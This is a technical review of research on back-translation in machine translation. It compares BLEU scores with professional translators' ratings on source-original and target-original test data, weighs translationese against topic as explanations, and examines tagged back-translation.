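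One of the test sets, Flores-200, consists of English sentences and their human translations, so its tests out of English are source-original. On these tests, back-translation raised ChrF++, which counts matching runs of characters and words, by 6.8 points for English to Odia (from 18.0 to 24.8) and 7.8 points for English to Swahili (from 38.0 to 45.8). In the opposite direction, where the reference is the original English, the gains were 5.7 points for Odia and 4.6 for Swahili.

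## What causes the split: source text, reference text or topic

In the target-original half of a WMT test set, the source text is a translation, the reference is natural text, and the articles come from the target language's press. Back-translated training pairs have the same three features, and any of them could explain why back-translation raises BLEU so much more on that half.

The experiments point to the reference text as the main cause of the split. Topic seems to matter too, but it is much harder to isolate. If the source text were responsible, a system trained on back-translated data should gain whenever its input is a translation, whatever the reference. If the reference were responsible, the gain should disappear when a translation replaces the natural reference. If familiar topics were responsible, the gain should depend on which articles are tested, regardless of whether the source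 or reference is a translation.

### Translated input

Edunov and colleagues began with the source-original half. They had professional translators translate each reference back into the source language, which produced a second, translated version of the source sentence (X** in their notation). In an invented example, the English sentence "A fire broke out in a Cologne warehouse on Saturday night" might come back from German as "On Saturday night there was a fire in a warehouse in Cologne". They ran the systems on both versions and used BLEU to score the results against the same reference. The table shows how the scores changed when the translated version replaced the natural one.

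| Direction | Without back-translation | With back-translation | Extra benefit to back-translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | 33.7 → 39.7 (+6.0) | 32.3 → 39.2 (+6.9) | 0.9 |
| German to English | 40.3 → 46.9 (+6.6) | 38.6 → 45.6 (+7.0) | 0.4 |
| English to Russian | 31.3 → 42.8 (+11.5) | 31.9 → 44.0 (+12.1) | 0.6 |
| Russian to English | 43.8 → 49.9 (+6.1) | 41.2 → 47.6 (+6.4) | 0.3 |

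Translated input raised both systems' scores by at least 6 points, but it helped the system trained with back-translation only 0.3 to 0.9 points more than the other, which is far less than the split. For English to German, back-translation lowered BLEU by 1.4 points on the source-original half and raised it by 7.6 on the target-original half, a difference of 9.0 points. Translated input accounts for 0.9 of those points, and for an even smaller share of the difference in the other three directions.

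The experiment reproduces the target-original half quite closely, because in both the input is a human translation of the reference. This is also why the overall rise of 6 to 12 points probably overstates how much easier translated text is to translate. Where the reference differed from the original sentence, the new input differed in the same way, so a faithful translation of the new input would match the reference better.

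### Natural references

For the opposite test, Edunov and colleagues kept the translated input of the target-original half and changed the reference. They had translators translate that input back into the target language, then used BLEU to compare the systems' output with this double translation (Y**) instead of the natural text. The output was the same in both cases. Each cell gives the score without and with back-translation.

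| Direction | Natural reference | Double-translated reference |
|---|---|---|
| English to German | 31.3 → 38.9 (+7.6) | 39.5 → 41.8 (+2.3) |
| German to English | 43.0 → 48.7 (+5.7) | 63.6 → 61.2 (−2.4) |
| English to Russian | 40.5 → 50.6 (+10.1) | 49.5 → 50.4 (+0.9) |
| Russian to English | 31.8 → 40.3 (+8.5) | 44.4 → 38.7 (−5.7) |

Edunov and colleagues published the scores in the last column but not the differences, which are simple subtractions. The advantage of back-translation fell by between 5.3 points (English to German) and 14.2 points (Russian to English). They also calculated the four alternatives to BLEU for English to German, and the advantage shrank by between 63% and 78% on all four.

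The double translations may be unusually literal. Translators made them sentence by sentence from text that was itself a translation, and a BLEU score of 63.6 against a single human reference is very high. Literal references favour the system with the more literal output, so the two negative figures are weak evidence that back-translation made the output worse. Literal references are a much less plausible explanation for the advantage shrinking in all four directions.

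A natural reference also contains details that its translation has lost. In the headline about the Los Angeles loft, Microsoft's translator could not have known from the Chinese that the "factory building design" had been an "industrial loft". Back-translation trains a system to produce the natural sentence from an imperfect translation of it, so the system may have learned to guess such details. A correct guess would raise its score only against a natural reference. Swapping the references therefore can't show whether a gain comes from natural style or from recovering the original wording.

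Taken together, the two swaps give four combinations of source and reference. These are the average effects of back-translation on BLEU over the four directions:

| Source | Reference | Effect of back-translation |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | Translated | −1.3 |
| Double-translated | Translated | −0.7 |
| Translated | Double-translated | −1.2 |
| Translated | Natural | +8.0 |

The gain is large only when the reference is natural text. *Translationese as a Language in "Multilingual" NMT* (2019) points out that pairs with both a natural source and a natural reference are lacking, so the effect of natural references is known only for translated input.

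The swaps also limit what topic can explain, because the advantage disappears even though the articles stay the same. If back-translation had only made the system more accurate on familiar subjects, its scores should improve against either reference. But topic could still affect scores through wording. Training on 226 million sentences of German news exposes a system to the way German papers report a football result, so its output will match a German reporter's phrasing more often than a translator's.

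### What the output resembles

The reference explanation assumes that systems trained on back-translated data write more like natural text. Edunov and colleagues tested this for English to German. They translated the same 76 million English news sentences with each system and trained two language models, one on each system's German output. Low perplexity under one of these models means that a text resembles the output of that system.

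| Test text | Model of output without back-translation | Model of output with back-translation |
|---|---|---|
| German translated from English | 37.2 | 36.8 |
| Natural German | 82.2 | 57.4 |

The paper's text gives the last two figures in the opposite order from its table, but only the table's order fits the argument. The two systems' output is about equally close to translated German, which would explain why their BLEU scores barely differ when the references are translations. The output of the system trained on back-translated data is much closer to natural German than the other system's.

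Topic cannot easily explain the difference between 82.2 and 57.4, because both language models were trained on translations of the same English articles. Topic probably does contribute to the difference between the rows. The translated German came from English-language news, as did the models' training text, while the natural German came from German newspapers and will have contained names and events that were less common in the training text.

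Edunov and colleagues also conclude that the output of both systems, with and without back-translation, reads more like translators' writing than native authors'. They base this partly on BLEU being higher against the double translations than against the natural references. The systems without back-translation show this pattern in all four directions, but those with it show it only in the two German directions. With back-translation, the English-to-Russian system scored 50.6 against natural text and 50.4 against double translations, and the Russian-to-English system scored 40.3 and 38.7.

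### News from different countries

Bogoychev and Sennrich note that French newspapers cover topics such as local elections in Quebec, while the English articles in WMT are mostly about American or international affairs. Back-translation for a French-to-English system adds English news, so it adapts the system to the topics of the target-original half. A match in topic would also explain why back-translation raises scores far more when the same 500 sentences are used as references than when they are used as input.

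To separate style from topic, Bogoychev and Sennrich trained one language model on natural English news and another on French news that a machine had translated into English. They then measured perplexity on four kinds of English text:

| Test text | Model of natural English news | Model of machine-translated French news |
|---|---|---|
| Natural English | 101.9 | 118.7 |
| English news after human translation into French and machine translation back | 98.0 | 99.7 |
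| French news in human translation | 114.0 | 111.9 |
| French news in machine translation | 102.3 | 94.4 |

The second row is the most informative because the round-trip text has English topics but a translated style. The model of natural English should fit this text clearly better if only topic mattered, and the other model should if only style mattered. The two models fit it nearly equally well, so Bogoychev and Sennrich conclude that topic and style both matter and roughly balance.

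The tie may understate the role of style. The translated training text was generated by sampling, which makes it noisy and puts the model trained on it at a disadvantage. The French version of the experiment shows this. The test text was English news that people had translated into French, so a model trained on machine-translated English news should have done better on both topic and style. But its perplexity was 118.0, worse than the 114.0 of a model trained on natural French. Allowing for a similar disadvantage in English would put the model trained on translated text slightly ahead on the round-trip text.

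A second experiment tested whether a translation system can detect a sentence's original language. A French-to-English system trained only on synthetic pairs, both forward-translated and back-translated, learned to begin each output with a label for the original language. It labelled 83% of its training sentences correctly. On the test sets, it labelled 89.4% of the French originals as French, but also 51% of the French sentences that people had translated from English.

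Bogoychev and Sennrich summarise this as 69% accuracy on human-translated test data. The figure appears to be the average over both groups, since the system was right about only 49% of the translated sentences. It still labelled originals as French far more often than it did translations, so it had learned some real difference between the two. That difference can't be errors typical of machine translation, because people wrote all the test sentences. It could be the style of translated text or the topic, and the experiment can't separate them.

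### How much topics differ, and what that does

Shen, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *The Source-Target Domain Mismatch Problem in Machine Translation*, measured the difference in topic directly. They put everything into one language by using human translations, described each sentence by its topics, and computed

score = (s_ST + s_TS) / (s_SS + s_TT)

Here s_ST is the average topical similarity between sentences from the source language and those from the target language, and s_SS and s_TT are the averages within each group. A score of 1 means both groups cover the same topics, and 0 means they have none in common. For WMT news paired with English, the score was 0.79 for German and Finnish, 0.76 for Russian and 0.65 for Chinese, where the articles included much more local news.

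They also checked that translated style was not driving these scores. They trained a simple classifier to tell natural sentences in a German–English test set from double-translated versions of the same sentences. It was right 58% of the time using word frequencies and 52% using topics alone, where guessing would give 50%. When the natural and translated sentences came from different articles, it was right 64% of the time using topics alone. Some of what earlier classifiers recognised as translationese may therefore have been subject matter. But this classifier's only input was which words a single sentence contained, so it could not detect unusual word order, one of the main traces a source language leaves.

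To see how a mismatch affects back-translation, Shen and colleagues built French-to-English systems from 20,000 human-translated pairs and tested them on European Parliament speeches. The 100,000 English sentences for back-translation came from the same parliament, from film subtitles, or from a mixture of the two. The gain from back-translation shrank as the share of subtitles rose. When all the sentences came from subtitles, forward translation of French speeches did better than back-translation, which needed about three times as much text to catch up.

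A topic mismatch can therefore weaken back-translation on source-original text, even when the reference stays the same. It is less clear how far this applies to WMT. Parliament and subtitles scored 0.29 on the measure above, but they differ in genre as well as topic. An even mixture of the two scored 0.78, close to the score for German–English news, though the two scores are based on different sets of topics.

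Wang and colleagues give topic a larger role. They use the term *language coverage bias* for differences in what people write about in each language, as opposed to how translators write. Training data rarely records the original language, so they estimated it for each pair of a source sentence x and a target sentence y:

score = log P(x) − log P(y) + c

The first probability comes from a language model of the source language and the second from a model of the target language. The constant c is tuned on sentences of known origin. A positive score marks a pair as source-original. On test sets with known labels, the method reached F1 scores (a combined measure of precision and coverage) of 84 to 92 out of 100.

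In the Chinese–English training data, the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two groups' vocabularies was nearly six times as large for nouns, verbs and adjectives as for the remaining, mostly grammatical words. Part of this difference comes from the method, because language models assign higher probability to familiar subjects, so sorting texts by their scores also separates them by subject.

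The effect on the translations is better evidence. Wang and colleagues trained Chinese-to-English systems on source-original pairs, target-original pairs and all the data, then tested them on source-original text. The systems scored 27.8, 20.6 and 27.5 BLEU respectively. The target-original system also left out content, translating a sentence that calls the hairy crab the best-known ambassador of the town of Bacheng without mentioning the crab or the town's name. Six people compared 500 pairs of outputs and preferred the source-original system in 37% of cases and the target-original system in 21%.

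Translated style doesn't explain why a system would leave out a crab, so the training topics probably do affect accuracy. This effect should be easiest to see in Chinese, because its WMT news differs most from English news. On a 100-point measure of how well the systems translated nouns, source-original training was ahead by 8.0 points for Chinese to English, 4.5 for German to English and 1.6 for English to German. All these training pairs were human translations or mined from the web, so the comparison doesn't directly test the effect of synthetic text.

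Wang and colleagues raise a related objection to perplexity as a measure of fluency. An English language model gave the output of their target-original system a perplexity of 25.9, compared with 31.0 for the source-original one. When they replaced the nouns, verbs and adjectives with grammatical labels, the values fell to 13.4 and 14.2. Much of the apparent fluency therefore came from the choice of content words, since a word such as "Bacheng" makes a sentence harder to predict. This replacement also hides some real differences in style, such as a preference for "commence" over "start". The objection has less force against the test with two language models, since both had learned from translations of the same articles.

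### The same split with human translations

The direction in which people translated the training data can produce a similar split without any synthetic text. Ni, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *Original or Translated?*, used speeches from the European Parliament, where the records show which language each speaker used. For each of five language pairs, they collected 92,000 to 248,000 training pairs in each translation direction, then varied the share of source-original pairs while keeping the total fixed. The table gives BLEU on the source-original and target-original halves of their test sets, in that order.

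| Source-original share of training data | German to English | English to German |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 24.7 / 35.9 | 21.2 / 26.3 |
| 50% | 30.9 / 34.5 | 27.3 / 24.7 |
| 100% | 31.3 / 27.1 | 28.9 / 20.3 |

In both directions, which half scores higher depends on the training data. Ni and colleagues conclude that target-original test sentences do not always inflate BLEU, and they recommend reporting both halves along with the direction of the training data. The pattern also appeared on WMT's 2014 news test, although the systems had trained only on parliamentary speeches. For German to English, the two halves scored 14.2 and 19.1 when the training data had no source-original pairs, and 16.0 and 12.9 when it had only source-original pairs. Shared parliamentary topics can't explain that result, though German speakers in parliament and German newspapers may still share some concerns.

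Ni and colleagues also added synthetic text to an even mixture of the two kinds of pair. On the 2014 news test, back-translation raised BLEU by 1.9 to 2.2 points on the source-original half and by 2.3 to 3.7 on the target-original half. The target-original half gained more in all four directions on the news test and in nine of ten on the parliamentary one. The exception was French to German, where the source-original half gained 0.2 points more. These results hardly support the paper's claim that the gain from back-translation can also be larger on the source-original half.

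To control for content, they matched each source-original training pair with a target-original one of similar length and meaning, using a neural measure of sentence similarity, and trained new systems on the matched sets. The table shows the lead in BLEU from training in the same direction as the test rather than the opposite direction, before and after matching. The leads are calculated from the published scores.

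| Direction | Source-original test | Target-original test |
|---|---|---|
| German to English | 6.7 → 5.4 | 8.8 → 7.2 |
| German to French | 6.1 → 4.2 | 8.8 → 7.8 |
| Spanish to French | 5.1 → 2.3 | 6.3 → 5.1 |

In five of these six comparisons, more than two-thirds of the lead remained. This is the most direct evidence that topic and sentence length explain less than half of the effect, at least in parliamentary speeches. The evidence is still rough, because the matched sets were only about half the size of the full ones and some of the matches were loose. One pairs a call for a democratic European Union with a call for a common energy policy. The other directions are harder to use because of probable misprints. For example, the paper gives identical scores for English–French and English–Spanish before matching, and several columns after matching appear to be swapped.

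Ni and colleagues emphasise a different result, for both halves of the test together. They estimate that source-original training, with content and length controlled, can improve BLEU by up to 12.25 points. That figure comes from Spanish to English, where the system trained on target-original pairs scored only 21.7 and 25.2 after matching, far below similar systems. When the two halves are averaged in the same way, the effect in the other nine directions is between −1.8 and +3.5 points. They trained each system only once, so a single bad training run could account for the outlier.

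## What human judges said about back-translated systems

When the input is natural text, BLEU shows roughly no benefit from back-translation, but professional translators who rated the same output found an improvement in every direction they judged. BLEU overstated the benefit on the target-original half, and therefore in the pooled score.

Later papers often summarise the research differently. *The USYD-JD Speech Translation System for IWSLT 2021* (2021) mentions recent findings that back-translation improves performance on target-original test sets rather than source-original ones. It cites Zhang and Toral, and Graham and colleagues, but neither group tested the same system with and without back-translation. Edunov and colleagues did, and their BLEU scores fit this summary, but their human ratings contradict it.

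### Ratings by professional translators

Edunov and colleagues hired certified translators who were native speakers of the target language and fluent in the source language. Three translators scored each translation from 1 to 100 for correctness and completeness. They saw the source sentence but did not know which system had produced the translation. If all three scores were more than 30 points apart, the researchers repeated the evaluation for that sentence. Because the translators worked from the source sentence, the wording of a reference could not influence their scores as it influences BLEU.

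Some raters are stricter than others, so the researchers converted every score to a z-score:

z = (score − the rater's average score) / the standard deviation of the rater's scores

They averaged the z-scores for each sentence and then over all sentences. A gain of 0.1 is a tenth of a standard deviation, or two points on the original scale for a rater whose scores had a standard deviation of 20 points. The table shows the ratings without and with back-translation.

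| Direction | Source-original half | Target-original half |
|---|---|---|
| English to German | −0.18 → −0.05 (+0.13) | −0.01 → 0.10 (+0.11) |
| German to English | −0.07 → 0.03 (+0.10) | 0.06 → 0.13 (+0.07) |
| English to Russian | −0.66 → −0.35 (+0.31) | 0.06 → 0.16 (+0.10) |
| Russian to English | −0.37 → −0.12 (+0.25) | −0.02 → 0.07 (+0.09) |

All eight gains were statistically significant at the 5% level. On average, back-translation raised the ratings by 0.20 on the source-original half and by 0.09 on the target-original half, while BLEU fell by 1.3 points on the source-original half and rose by 8.0 on the target-original half. For Russian to English, BLEU on natural text fell by 2.6 points while the human rating rose by a quarter of a standard deviation.

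The ratings show that back-translation helped natural text at least as much as translated text, which could not have been inferred from BLEU. They are not enough to conclude that it helped natural text twice as much. Most of the difference between the halves comes from Russian, and in the two German directions it is only 0.02 or 0.03. The target-original half also had less room for improvement. Without back-translation, the English-to-Russian system already scored 0.06 there, compared with −0.66 on natural text.

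The translators also rated output for the double-translated sources, which have the same content as the source-original half but in a translator's wording. Back-translation raised these ratings by 0.08 and 0.09 in the two German directions and by 0.16 and 0.17 in the two Russian ones. Each gain is smaller than the corresponding one on the natural originals. If back-translation mainly taught a system to handle translated input, the gains should have been larger on the double-translated sources than on the originals.

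To check the method, the researchers had translators rate the English-to-German output again, this time by how close it was to the reference. The two kinds of rating correlated at 0.90. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 0.55 to 0.98, because the comparison covered only a few combinations of system and test text.

To test fluency separately, Edunov and colleagues showed native speakers pairs of translations without the source sentence and asked which was more fluent.

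| Direction | Back-translated system preferred | Other system preferred | Draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| German to English | 28 | 16 | 63 |
| English to German | 50 | 33 | 18 |
| English to Russian | 37 | 21 | 42 |

The paper reports 100 judgements per direction, but the first row adds up to 107, so at least one figure is probably wrong. It also describes all three preferences as significant at the 5% level, but a two-sided sign test that ignores the draws gives p-values of about 0.10, 0.08 and 0.05. The evidence is therefore weaker than the paper claims, though the preference goes the same way in all three languages.

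Edunov and colleagues were assessing systems from their own laboratory at Facebook. Hiding the systems' identities kept the raters from favouring Facebook's method, but the researchers still made choices such as which systems to compare and which results to publish, so evidence from other groups is important.

### Rankings in the WMT competition

Facebook's English-to-German entry ranked first in WMT's 2018 human evaluation but sixth by BLEU. Edunov and colleagues report a similar result in 2019, when a system that relied on large-scale back-translation ranked first with human judges and eighth by BLEU.

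An appendix by Zhang and Toral splits the 2018 ratings by original language. It lists Facebook's entry as "online-Z", which can be inferred because the other 15 names match those in Facebook's own list. On source-original text, Facebook's system ranked tenth by BLEU but had the highest average human rating, 83.6 out of 100. The next system had 81.9. Microsoft's system, which scored 6.7 BLEU points higher than Facebook's on these sentences, had 81.6.

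On target-original text, Facebook's lead was larger (87.4 to 84.1), and Zhang and Toral found it significant. Its lead on source-original text was too small for them to rank it in a group of its own. Human judges can therefore rate a system at least level with the best even when it is well behind on BLEU for natural text, though these human rankings, like the BLEU rankings, don't isolate the effect of back-translation.

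### A second comparison, in French

Bogoychev and Sennrich ran a more controlled test outside Facebook, though Sennrich had helped to introduce back-translation for neural systems and so was not disinterested. They took 1,008 sentences from the French-to-English test sets, half originally French and half originally English. Four native English speakers rated translations by three systems: one trained without synthetic data, one with back-translations and one with forward translations. The recurrent network had produced both kinds of synthetic data.

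The raters scored fluency and adequacy separately on five-point scales. For fluency, they saw only the translations and rated them from 1 ("incomprehensible") to 5 ("flawless English"), with 3 meaning "non-native English" and 4 "good English". For adequacy, they also saw the reference. They ignored bad English and judged how much of the reference's meaning each translation conveyed.

| Added data | Adequacy, source-original | Adequacy, target-original | Fluency, source-original | Fluency, target-original |
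|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.18 | 4.05 | 3.87 | 3.96 |
| Back-translation | 4.15 | 4.14 | 4.05 | 4.10 |
| Forward translation | 4.10 | 3.98 | 3.60 | 3.70 |

Raters found the back-translation system the most fluent on both halves. On source-original text, the three systems' adequacy scores did not differ significantly (p = 0.24), so this study found no gain in accuracy on natural text. A developer who chose a system by its BLEU on source-original text would usually have picked forward translation, which scored highest in most years but which raters found the least fluent.

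One of the paper's examples shows how this can happen. The French sentence *Espérons que cela ne sera pas le cas* has the reference translation "Let us hope that this is not the case." The forward-translation system produced "Let us hope that this will not be the case", which shares most of its words with the reference. The back-translation system produced "Hopefully that won't happen", which is good English with the right meaning but shares only the word "that" with the reference.

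The raters often disagreed, with average agreement between pairs of 0.16 for fluency and 0.26 for adequacy, where 1 would be perfect. Individual raters were also inconsistent when they saw the same sentence twice, with agreement of 0.28 to 0.47 for fluency and 0.50 to 0.69 for adequacy. Like a small sample, this inconsistency casts more doubt on the finding of equal adequacy than on the fluency result. The significance tests are also limited because none compares back-translation directly with the system that had no synthetic data. They compare either all three systems at once or back-translation with forward translation.

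### A post-editor that lowered BLEU and raised ratings

Freitag, Caswell and Roy (2019) found an even larger conflict between BLEU and human judgement in *APE at Scale and its Implications on MT Evaluation Biases*. They built an automatic post-editor, a model that rewrites the output of a translation system. To train it for German, they machine-translated 216.5 million German news sentences into English and back, and the model learned to turn each round-trip version into the original sentence. As in back-translation, the training pairs had machine-made input and natural output, but both sides were in German.

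The post-editor works only from the German output, without the English source. For example, the translation system translated the headline "Obama receives Netanyahu" as *Obama erhält Netanjahu*, using the verb for receiving a letter or parcel. The post-editor changed it to *Obama empfängt Netanjahu*, using the verb for receiving a guest.

Crowd workers rated the output for fluency on a five-point scale. They also saw the source and decided whether the translation contradicted it. The accuracy figures below are the percentage of translations judged free of contradictions. All results are for English-to-German translation of sentences originally written in English (source-original).

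| System | 2016: BLEU | Fluency | Accuracy | 2017: BLEU | Fluency | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-translated pairs only | 38.2 | 4.49 | 94.4% | 31.6 | 4.52 | 94.6% |
| The same, post-edited | 32.2 | 4.59 | 95.0% | 28.5 | 4.58 | 94.8% |
| With back-translation | 38.7 | 4.64 | 95.8% | 32.6 | 4.65 | 95.4% |
| The same, post-edited | 32.9 | 4.63 | 96.2% | 29.2 | 4.68 | 96.4% |
| Human reference | – | 4.67 | 98.6% | – | 4.70 | 99.2% |

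On the 2016 test set, post-editing cut BLEU from 38.2 to 32.2, but human judges rated both fluency and accuracy slightly higher. A six-point loss is very large in this field, and most researchers who saw only the BLEU score would have abandoned the method. On the German-original half of the same test set, post-editing raised BLEU from 29.9 to 35.7.

The improvements in the ratings are small, and the paper gives no significance tests. Its claim that post-editing made the output consistently more fluent and more accurate is a little too strong, since fluency fell from 4.64 to 4.63 for the back-translated system in 2016. The ratings are better evidence against the collapse in quality that the BLEU scores suggest than they are for an improvement.

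The first and third rows of the table also test back-translation itself. On natural English text, adding back-translated data with noise raised fluency by 0.15 and 0.13, accuracy by 1.4 and 0.8 percentage points, and BLEU by 0.5 and 1.0 points. On the German-original half, BLEU rose by 7.7 and 5.8 points and fluency by 0.14 and 0.05. Again, the BLEU gain was almost entirely on the German-original half, while the raters saw an improvement on both halves.

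### Whether quality falls on natural text

Marie and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion from Edunov's group. They write that systems trained on large amounts of back-translated data "may largely worsen the translation quality of original texts". Their only evidence is BLEU scores. They cite the Edunov paper to support their finding that back-translation partly explains why systems do better on translated text, but do not discuss the paper's human ratings.

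A loss of a few BLEU points is poor evidence that a back-translated system translates worse. Human ratings of Russian-to-English translations rose while BLEU fell by 2.6 points, and post-edited German translations lost six points without a drop in ratings. However, no human evaluation has covered losses as large as the worst that Marie and colleagues found.

The systems also differed in their synthetic sources. Marie and colleagues used the most probable translations, which tend to lower BLEU on natural text much more than the sampled translations Bogoychev and Sennrich used or the noised ones Freitag and colleagues used. The favourable human ratings therefore may not apply to the systems with the largest BLEU losses.

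Some of those losses could well be real. Bogoychev and Sennrich noticed that their back-translation system tended to copy confusing French sentences instead of translating them. In one case it returned a French sentence about Ségolène Royal and Nicolas Sarkozy with only the final verb changed. Their forward-translation system never did this on French originals. A system that often copied its input would lose many BLEU points, and human raters would mark it down too. A BLEU score alone doesn't show how much of a loss comes from such failures and how much from harmless rewording, so the claim of lower quality remains untested for these systems.

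### Fluent output and accurate output

Edunov and colleagues conclude that back-translation makes translations more accurate. They also suggest that people prefer the output because it is more fluent. Their main ratings cannot separate these explanations, because the translators who judged the output gave each translation a single score. The translators were told to judge correctness and completeness, so if fluency explains the higher scores, they let style affect their judgement of the content.

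The two studies that asked about fluency and accuracy separately both found that back-translation improved fluency on natural text. For accuracy, Freitag and colleagues found a small gain and Bogoychev and Sennrich found none. The difference could come from the languages, the type of synthetic data or the questions. A rater looking for contradictions may pass a translation that leaves something out, but a rater comparing its meaning with a reference should mark it down. On this evidence, back-translation probably makes translations of natural text more fluent, and any gain in accuracy is small.

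Greater fluency helps people who read translations. It also can't be cleanly separated from accuracy, since *Obama erhält Netanjahu* is both unnatural and wrong. But a system that has learned to write like a news reporter can make mistakes that look like ordinary news. Bogoychev and Sennrich cite a sentence about Xindu, a place that had so far escaped violence. Their back-translation system wrote "Xinhua has so far escaped such violence". Xinhua is China's state news agency, and its name was far more common in the system's training data. The forward-translation system wrote "Xunfair". Both names are wrong, but a reader with no French is much more likely to suspect "Xunfair".

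The same back-translation system tended to add "he said" after quotations. It did so for a French athlete's remark about making progress at each competition, although the source sentence does not name the speaker or indicate the speaker's sex. Native speakers who compare translations for fluency without seeing the source cannot notice such an addition, and may prefer the version that contains it.

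The German ratings suggest that fluency can approach the human level well before accuracy does. On the 2016 English-original sentences, the back-translated system scored 4.64 for fluency and the human reference 4.67. Yet raters found contradictions in 4.2% of the system's translations and 1.4% of the human ones. In 2017 the shares were 4.6% and 0.8%.

*INVAR-Agri* (2026), a paper about finding discrepancies in translated manuals for farm machinery, cites a pilot study in which users trusted fluent but wrong translations more than disfluent ones. A back-translated system could therefore mislead more readers who can't read the source, even if it makes only as many errors as its predecessor.

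## Marking synthetic training data with a tag

Ordinary back-translation doesn't mark which source sentences people wrote and which a machine produced. In *Tagged Back-Translation*, Caswell, Chelba and Grangier (2019) put one reserved token in front of every synthetic source sentence. Human-translated pairs get no token, and neither do the sentences the trained system is given to translate. With the tag, back-translation no longer causes large BLEU losses on source-original text, though target-original text still gains more.

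### Why noise helps

Adding noise to the synthetic source sentences often improves back-translation. *Understanding Back-Translation at Scale* attributed this to the sentences' greater variety, but Caswell and colleagues proposed that noise helps by marking them as synthetic. Noise turns "Raise the child, love the child" into "Raise child love child, the", which is a poor imitation of human English but easy to recognise. A system that can tell synthetic pairs from real ones can learn good German from the synthetic pairs without applying their flaws, such as word-for-word translation, to ordinary input.

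In one experiment, noise was added to the source side of human-translated English–German pairs to measure how much damage it does. Even when every English training sentence was scrambled, BLEU on well-formed English fell only from 28.1 to 25.6 on the 2017 test set. Noise therefore preserves most of the useful information in the training data but adds none.

They then trained English-to-German systems with 24 million back-translated sentences. The scores are average BLEU on the test sets from 2013 to 2018.

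| Training data | BLEU |
|---|---|
| Human-translated pairs only | 32.05 |
| With back-translations | 33.12 |
| With noised back-translations | 34.70 |
| With tagged back-translations | 34.83 |
| With tagged and noised back-translations | 34.52 |
| Noise on all source sentences, human and synthetic | 32.07 |
| The same, with a tag on the synthetic ones | 33.53 |

The tag works as well as noise, and the two together work no better than either alone. The last two rows are the best evidence for the new explanation. When all the source sentences are noisy, noise can't mark the synthetic ones, and adding a tag raises BLEU by 1.46 points, close to the 1.58 points that noise added when only the synthetic sentences had it. Noise also lowered BLEU by about a point when the system trained on synthetic pairs alone, where extra variety should still have helped.

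This is a strong case for this kind of noise. Caswell and colleagues did not test sampled translations, so it doesn't settle why those work well. Sampled sentences are probably easy to recognise too, but they are also more varied.

The tag worked better than noise in other languages. For English to Romanian, with 0.6 million human-translated pairs, noise lowered BLEU by 0.6 points compared with plain back-translation, while the tag raised it by 0.4. For English to French, with 41 million pairs, plain back-translation cut BLEU from 32.8 to 29.2, and adding the tag raised it to 34.1.

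Tagging forward translations made no substantial difference, and the tagged systems often scored about 0.2 points lower. All these scores come from pooled test sets, so they can't show which half of the test improved.

### Tagged systems on each half of the test

Marie and colleagues reported the missing split. They took the systems described earlier that had large losses on source-original text and trained versions of them with tagged back-translated data. The table shows the change in BLEU relative to a system trained without back-translated data.

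| Test set | Source-original, untagged | Source-original, tagged | Target-original, untagged | Target-original, tagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to French, 2014 | −12.1 | +1.5 | +6.1 | +3.0 |
| French to English, 2015 | −3.1 | −0.8 | +3.5 | +1.6 |
| German to English, 2018 | −1.0 | 0.0 | +10.4 | +7.0 |
| English to German, 2018 | −5.9 | +0.8 | +3.8 | +4.3 |

On source-original text, the tagged system scored higher than the untagged one in all 32 comparisons. Compared with a system trained without back-translation, its BLEU score changed by −1.0 to +1.5 points, with an average gain of 0.3. The tag therefore prevents a loss in BLEU on natural text but raises it very little above the score without back-translation.

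On the test sets from 2014 onwards, the average gain on the target-original half fell from 5.3 points without the tag to 3.8 with it, although the English-to-German gain was slightly larger with the tag. The gap between the two halves shrank from 9.2 points to 3.4.

The tag mattered even more with larger amounts of synthetic text. With 76.6 million back-translations, the untagged English-to-French system lost 17.6 points on source-original text from 2014, while the tagged one still gained 1.5. Even with the tag, however, raising the number of German-to-English back-translations from 25 million to 150 million turned an average source-original gain of 0.2 points into a loss of 0.7.

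Among systems trained on only 200,000 human-translated pairs, the tagged system scored higher on source-original text in 28 of 32 comparisons, by one point on average, compared with about four points for systems with plenty of parallel text. Marie and colleagues call the effect in these smaller-data systems negligible, which slightly understates it.

Both papers rely on BLEU alone, with no human comparison of tagged and untagged systems. BLEU did not show the improvement on natural text that human raters found in Edunov and colleagues' study. Some of the BLEU that the tag recovers could therefore come from output that sounds like translationese again.

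### Adding the tag at test time

If the system has learned to treat tagged and untagged sentences differently, putting the tag on a test sentence should change the translation. Caswell and colleagues tried this for English to German, and pooled BLEU fell by 2.9 points on average. The output was still reasonable, so the system had not learned to ignore a tagged source, but it copied more of the source text. The share of output words that also appeared in the source rose from 8.9% to 10.7%, close to the 11.4% in the back-translated training data, and the share of sentences that came out in English instead of German rose from 1.2% to 2.7%.

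Marie and colleagues repeated the test separately for sentences originally written in the source language and for the rest. These are the changes in BLEU when they added the tag:

| Test set | Natural source sentences | Translated source sentences |
|---|---|---|
| German to English, 2017 | −2.0 | +1.6 |
| German to English, 2018 | −2.6 | +3.4 |
| English to German, 2017 | −5.9 | +0.8 |
| English to German, 2018 | −9.6 | +1.6 |
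| French to English, 2012 | −7.5 | −3.1 |
| French to English, 2015 | −4.9 | +1.4 |
| English to French, 2012 | −10.1 | −0.3 |
| English to French, 2015 | −11.1 | +3.6 |

The tag lowered BLEU on natural sentences in every case and raised it on translated ones in six cases out of eight. Marie and colleagues conclude that the tag marks the input as translationese, which misleads the system when the input is natural and helps when it is a translation.

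The tag may also work partly as an instruction to write like a native author, because tagged training pairs have natural targets as well as machine-made sources. That would lower BLEU whenever the reference is a translation. The two exceptions in the table fit this explanation. Both come from 2012, when most of the references for these sentences were also translations, and BLEU fell even though the tag described the input correctly. Marie and colleagues suggest instead that the translationese of 2012 may have differed from the back-translations in training.

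Either way, the system has learned two ways of translating, and the tag switches between them. The test can't show how much of the loss of 2.0 to 11.1 points on natural text is worse translation and how much is a change of style. The extra copying suggests that at least some of it is worse translation.

### Tags that ask for natural output

The back-translation tag does not show which human-translated pairs have natural text on the target side. Riley and colleagues (2020) labelled the human-translated pairs too, in *Translationese as a Language in "Multilingual" NMT*. They treated translated French and natural French as two languages and selected between them with a token in front of the input, as multilingual systems often do. The user can then request natural French for a natural English sentence, a combination that never occurs in the training data.

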